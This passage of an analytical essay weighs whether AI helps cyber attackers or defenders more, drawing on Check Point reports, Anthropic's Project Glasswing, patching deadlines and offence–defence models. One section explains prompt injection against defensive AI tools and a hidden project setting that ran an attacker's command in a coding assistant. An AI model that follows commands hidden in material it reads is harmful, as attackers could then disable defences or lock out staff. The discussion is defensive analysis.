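Alex Spokoiny, Check Point's chief security and trust officer, raises a different objection. Even a good prevention system lets some attacks through, and Spokoiny argues in *Cyber resilience was always the goal. Frontier AI makes it urgent* that breaches are becoming more likely as advanced attacking tools spread. Organisations therefore need to be able to detect an intrusion, contain it and keep operating. Spokoiny writes that prevention "remains essential" but no longer treats it as enough.

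In the filter example, resilience means limiting the harm from the ten messages that get through. If an attacker uses one of them to get an employee's password, a second login check may still keep the attacker out. If it doesn't, the damage depends on what that employee's account can reach. Spokoiny recommends multi-factor authentication, which adds the second check, and least privilege, which means giving each account only the access it needs. Reducing the missed messages from ten to five would halve the number of chances an attacker gets, but limiting access reduces the harm from every break-in, including those that don't start with a message.

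Spokoiny still relies on AI, however, and wants automated systems to detect intrusions, sort alerts and begin the response without waiting for people, while analysts supervise and handle unusual cases. This supports Finkelstein's call to integrate AI into defences more than it supports Check Point's claim that protection requires an AI prevention engine. It also uses AI after an intruder has got in, when speed matters most. But Spokoiny gives no measurements of how well such systems perform, so the case for them rests on how fast attacks have become.

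### The exposure that AI tools add

The doubling of high-risk prompts that Finkelstein reported took about seven months. Their share of all prompts rose from 2% to 4% between October 2025 and May 2026, levelling off towards the end. The average user's prompts also rose, from 56 in December to 70 in May, so the amount of sensitive data leaving companies probably grew faster than that share did.

In the same report, between 87% and 93% of organisations had at least one high-risk prompt each month. If each prompt independently had a 2% chance of being high-risk, an organisation that sent only 100 prompts would have about an 87% chance of at least one. The figure therefore mostly reflects heavy use of AI. None of these numbers measures actual harm, since a prompt can contain confidential data that never reaches an attacker.

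These figures concern employees who use chatbots and similar services at work. They have little bearing on a filter that scores emails, so they are not a direct argument against AI-based prevention. They are more relevant to assistants that security staff use, especially if someone pastes passwords or details of a live incident into an outside service.

Defensive AI has a more specific weakness, called prompt injection. An LLM processes its instructions and the material it is working on as one continuous text, so an attacker can hide commands in an email or document and the model may follow them. Security tools are obvious targets because they have to read material from attackers. Check Point Research reports that its detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of everything it observed. The problem still looks rare on the open web. A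 study that Check Point cites found roughly 15,300 hidden instructions in a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one in 78,000.

The danger of a hidden instruction depends on what the tool is allowed to do. It might get one malicious email past a tool that can only score messages, but it could disable a defence or lock out staff if the tool can change firewall rules or close accounts. Check Point Research found a related weakness in Claude Code, where a setting hidden in a project's files could run an attacker's command as soon as the program opened the project. Anthropic has since fixed the weakness, but other coding assistants also load such files automatically.

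Companies can reduce this risk by giving defensive AI few permissions and requiring a person to approve actions that would be hard to reverse. Waiting for approval would bring back some of the delay that AI was supposed to remove, so the case for fully automatic defence is strongest for small, reversible actions, such as holding an email or disconnecting one laptop for an hour.

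## Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Defenders can benefit from AI and still end up worse off if attackers benefit more. The offence–defence balance shifts towards attackers when a technology makes attacks cheaper or faster relative to defence, and towards defenders when it does the opposite. If both sides improve equally, the balance does not change.

AI could help attackers first and defenders later. In the short run, organisations have to defend the software they already own with the staff they already have. Over time, developers can remove flaws before releasing a program, and organisations can replace old systems.

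Finkelstein has not clearly forecast which side will gain more. Their 2026 introduction offers "a record of what already happened". Their claim that the expertise barrier is shrinking compares skilled attackers with unskilled ones, so it suggests that the number of capable attackers will grow, but not that a larger share of attacks will succeed.

In the unsigned text of the 2026 report, Check Point Research writes that "whoever moves quicker wins", whether that is defenders who can patch at machine speed or attackers who get hold of equally capable AI. It adds that finding flaws is becoming easy and that the bottleneck is how fast people can review and deploy fixes. The report doesn't predict which side will win, but its argument implies that finding more flaws with AI helps defenders little unless they can also fix them faster.

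### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

A researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the developer privately. By convention, the researcher publishes the details 90 days later or about 45 days after a fix comes out, whichever comes first. In the meantime, the developer has to reproduce the problem, then write, test and release a fix. Then every customer has to install it.

Attackers can find a flaw before defenders do and exploit it as a zero-day. They can also wait for the fix and compare the old and new versions of the program to find where the flaw was. A fix therefore protects the customers who install it but puts the others in more danger.

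AI can shorten all of these steps, but not equally. A model can search code quickly, but a hospital still has to check that an update won't break its patient records. Attackers can be less careful because a failed exploit usually does them little harm and they can try again. This gives them a short-term advantage, even when defenders have equally good models.

### Project Glasswing

The largest test of AI in cyber defence began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model it had decided not to release generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five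 million times.

Anthropic reported the first results in a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that it found with Mythos in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Mythos was also very good at attack. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

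Fixing the flaws was much slower. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which make their code public and are often maintained by volunteers. Mythos rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical severity. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real flaws, though only 62.4% were as serious as Mythos had rated them. Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75, or about 14%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

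That 14% somewhat overstates the bottleneck, because many maintainers were still early in the 90-day period and some fixes appear without an announcement. But the average fix took two weeks, and if that average covers only finished fixes, it will rise as harder ones are completed. None of these numbers includes the time customers take to install the fixes.

Check Point Research uses Glasswing as its main example of the race, but gets some details wrong. It attributes all 10,000 flaws to Mythos working autonomously "across every major operating system and browser". Anthropic gave that total for its joint work with partners, which covered a wider range of important software. Anthropic's remark about every major operating system and browser came from the April announcement and referred to "thousands" of flaws.

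Check Point Research also writes that Mythos produced a working exploit on the first attempt in roughly 83% of cases. In its two announcements, Anthropic does not make this claim about the flaws found in Glasswing. The number may come from CyberGym, a benchmark on which Mythos scored 83.1%, according to OpenLink Software (2026). CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, which is easier than finding a new flaw and turning it into a complete attack.

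Access has widened since the spring. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply to a programme with three levels of access, all of which include Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model. Applicants still have to qualify, which should keep out many attackers. This gives defenders a head start, but probably a short one. Anthropic wrote in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, and criminals already steal other people's AI accounts. Google has reported the first zero-day exploit that attackers built with AI's help for mass use, according to Check Point Research.

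### Patching deadlines

Governments have responded to faster attacks by asking organisations to install fixes sooner. Check Point Research cites a US directive that gives federal civilian agencies three days from a flaw's disclosure to fix it, and Indian advice to act within 12 hours. Both exist, but the US deadline applies more narrowly than that description suggests.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA issued the directive on 10 June. It requires agencies to prioritise flaws by how exposed the system is, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the exploit and how much damage it allows (CISA, 2026). The three-day limit applies only when the system is exposed and attackers are exploiting the flaw, can automate the exploit and can use it to take full control, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching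 by Risk*. Agencies may defer work on lower-risk flaws.

The three-day limit applies to a disclosed flaw only if attackers are exploiting it. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet the new deadlines. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US government use, will require matching rules by the same date (FedRAMP, 2026).

India's 12-hour deadline for fixing some software flaws is guidance. In its *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026), the national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, says that organisations are "encouraged" to follow the recommendations according to their own risks. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the deadline applies where "feasible", and Infosecurity Magazine's *India's CERT-In Sets 12-Hour Patch Deadline for Exposed Flaws* describes it as an "indicative" target for internet-facing flaws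 that attackers are already exploiting. Organisations can also meet it by containing the problem, for instance by taking a system offline until they can repair it.

Suppose an exploit appears 10 hours after disclosure and both deadlines for installing the fix also run from disclosure. An organisation that takes the full three days is exposed for 62 hours, and one that takes 12 hours is exposed for two. If AI halves the attackers' time to five hours, each organisation is exposed for five hours longer. The slower organisation would cut its exposure by 60 hours if it installed the fix within 12 hours, which is far more than the five hours added by faster attackers.

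Under the US rule the exposure could be longer, because the three-day limit covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting. If the exploitation became known 24 hours after disclosure and the three days ran from then, the deadline would fall at hour 96, leaving 86 hours of exposure. If attackers were using the flaw before anyone disclosed it, no deadline could prevent the first attacks. This supports Check Point Research's point about the bottleneck, at least for organisations that take days to install a fix.

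### How quickly exploits appear

The 10-hour figure has a weak source. It appears in *Check Point CTO on AI's double-edged sword* (Jackson, 2026), an interview with Jonathan Zanger, Check Point's technology chief. Jackson attributes it to unnamed "recent industry data" and presents it as the median for "a growing share" of exploited vulnerabilities. Jackson does not say how large that share is, so the median for all exploited vulnerabilities may differ.

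In November, Zanger said that the median had been three to four months "just a few years ago" and was now a matter of days, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI-powered cyberattacks outpace security patches, expert warns*. In July, he had cited Check Point Research for a fall from about a year in 2021 to under a day. The two sets of figures may come from different collections of flaws, but they differ too much to establish a precise speed.

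Action1, which sells patching software, gives a less dramatic figure in *CISA BOD 26-04*. It found that attackers exploited 28.3% of vulnerabilities with publicly available exploits within 24 hours of disclosure. If the median time to exploitation for that group were 10 hours, the share would be at least half. Both figures could still be right, because Action1 may count flaws that attackers never used, while the median covers only those they did.

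Recent medians can also be misleadingly low. A flaw disclosed in January 2026 that attackers first exploit in 2027 can't yet appear in the data, whereas researchers have had five years to record slow attacks on flaws from 2021. If Check Point Research grouped flaws by year of disclosure, some of the apparent drop comes from this difference in observation time. The sources agree that attackers have become faster, and this general trend is more credible than any specific number of hours.

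In its own research, Check Point found that fewer than one in 12 vulnerability alerts were urgent once someone had checked whether attackers could exploit the flaw (reported in Davison, 2026, *The collapse of scarcity due to AI has changed cybersecurity forever*). Defenders could use AI to pick out the urgent alerts, which would save staff time without letting a model change anything on the network.

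### One opening or several steps

On 19 November 2026 Check Point Research published a paper on what it calls "a principle of gatekeeper asymmetry doom" in information security. The idea of an asymmetry between attackers and defenders is much older than current AI. It usually means that an attacker needs one opening, while a defender has to guard all of them.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, Garg and Dev compare that model with one that favours the defender. Their first example is a phishing email sent to all 1,000 employees of a company. If each employee independently has a 0.5% chance of falling for it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%.

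In the second model, the company checks every request for access, so the attacker has to succeed at several steps in a row, and the defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. If an attack has five steps and each has an 80% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

Garg and Dev, who work at the US telecoms company Comcast, predict that AI will narrow the gap between the two sides in both models, because the side that is already ahead has less room to improve. The numbers above fit this prediction. Better phishing emails can hardly raise the 99% chance that at least one employee makes a mistake, but AI defences that cut each employee's risk to 0.05% would lower it to about 39%. In the five-step attack, the attacker has more to gain, because raising the chance of success at each step from 80% to 95% would raise the overall chance from 33% to 77%.

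Garg and Dev did not test the prediction, and it leaves out repeated attempts. An attacker with a 33% chance of success on each of five independent attempts will succeed at least once about 86% of the time. AI makes extra attempts easy, so a company that relies on several layers of defence also has to notice failed attacks and respond before the next one. Still, in the second model, the attacker's advantage depends partly on how the defender builds the network, which a company can change without having to install every fix before attackers exploit the flaw.

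### Zafrir and Zanger

Check Point's chief executive, Nadav Zafrir, thinks attackers currently have the advantage. At a World Economic Forum panel in January 2026, he argued that they move faster because they face fewer regulatory constraints and collaborate better, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Defenders in the Age of AI* (2026). Neither reason depends on AI, although both could help criminals adopt it sooner. Asked about the next two years, Zafrir described a "tale of two cities", with the outcome depending on how well the security industry responded.

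Zafrir also said in CTech's *Check Point CEO* that AI "equalizes the starting conditions" and that "we are already lagging behind". He was talking about the competitive advantage that Check Point and Israel had built up over decades, not about attackers and defenders. His call in the same interview to use AI "to protect against AI" is closer to Finkelstein's argument. He made that recommendation without predicting whether it would be enough.

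Zanger puts more emphasis on how AI helps both sides. He told Jackson that AI raises attackers' productivity as much as everyone else's, but also lets Check Point's analysts monitor many more criminal groups. His goal is to make customers' security staff 20 times more efficient.

Zanger is more pessimistic about patching than the 2026 report, however. "You can't really outpatch a machine," he told The Jerusalem Post in November, and he recommended focusing on preventing attacks. Check Point Research treats patching at machine speed as the way defenders could win. If Zanger is right that they can't do it, AI favours attackers by the report's test, unless virtual patching or something similar blocks the exploit until the patch is applied.

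Gil Messing, the company's chief of staff, attributes slow patching to a more ordinary problem, a shortage of people to keep organisations' software up to date. He said organisations need to train more people, in an interview reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Software company chief warns threat of AI cyber warfare already here*. More trained staff would speed up patching without any new AI.

### The long run

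The case that AI favours defenders is stronger in the long run. A developer can scan a program before releasing it, when criminals have no copy to study and customers don't need to install a fix. Jessica Rosenworcel, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, made this point on the same panel as Zafrir. Removing a flaw then protects every future customer, while an attacker who finds one still has to break into each victim separately.

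Anthropic expects models like Mythos to make software much safer eventually, but warns of a dangerous period first, when people find flaws faster than they fix them. Marc Murtra, who chairs the telecoms company Telefónica, told the panel that the two sides were balanced for now and that defenders would probably win in the end. Neither forecast is conclusive, since Anthropic sells the models and Murtra was giving an opinion, but Mozilla's 271 fixes show that at least one well-staffed developer can use such models to make its software safer.

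Old systems could delay that outcome for years. Both the JADEPUFFER agent and the intruders on Check Point's management servers tried to exploit flaws that were several years old. Better models at software companies don't protect a machine whose owner never installs updates or whose maker has stopped issuing them. New software may also be less safe than the optimists expect, since Check Point Research reports that a substantial share of AI-generated code contains security flaws. If AI writes far more code, developers will need to scan and repair far more of it to keep software as secure as it is now.

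The gains are also likely to be uneven. Open-source maintainers had fixed 75 of the serious flaws Anthropic reported to them, while companies using its code-scanning product had fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The counts are not strictly comparable, because the second is not limited to serious flaws, but Anthropic attributes much of the difference in speed to the companies repairing their own code. A bank with its own developers could therefore become safer while a small clinic that has to wait for a supplier's update, and for someone to install it, becomes easier to attack.
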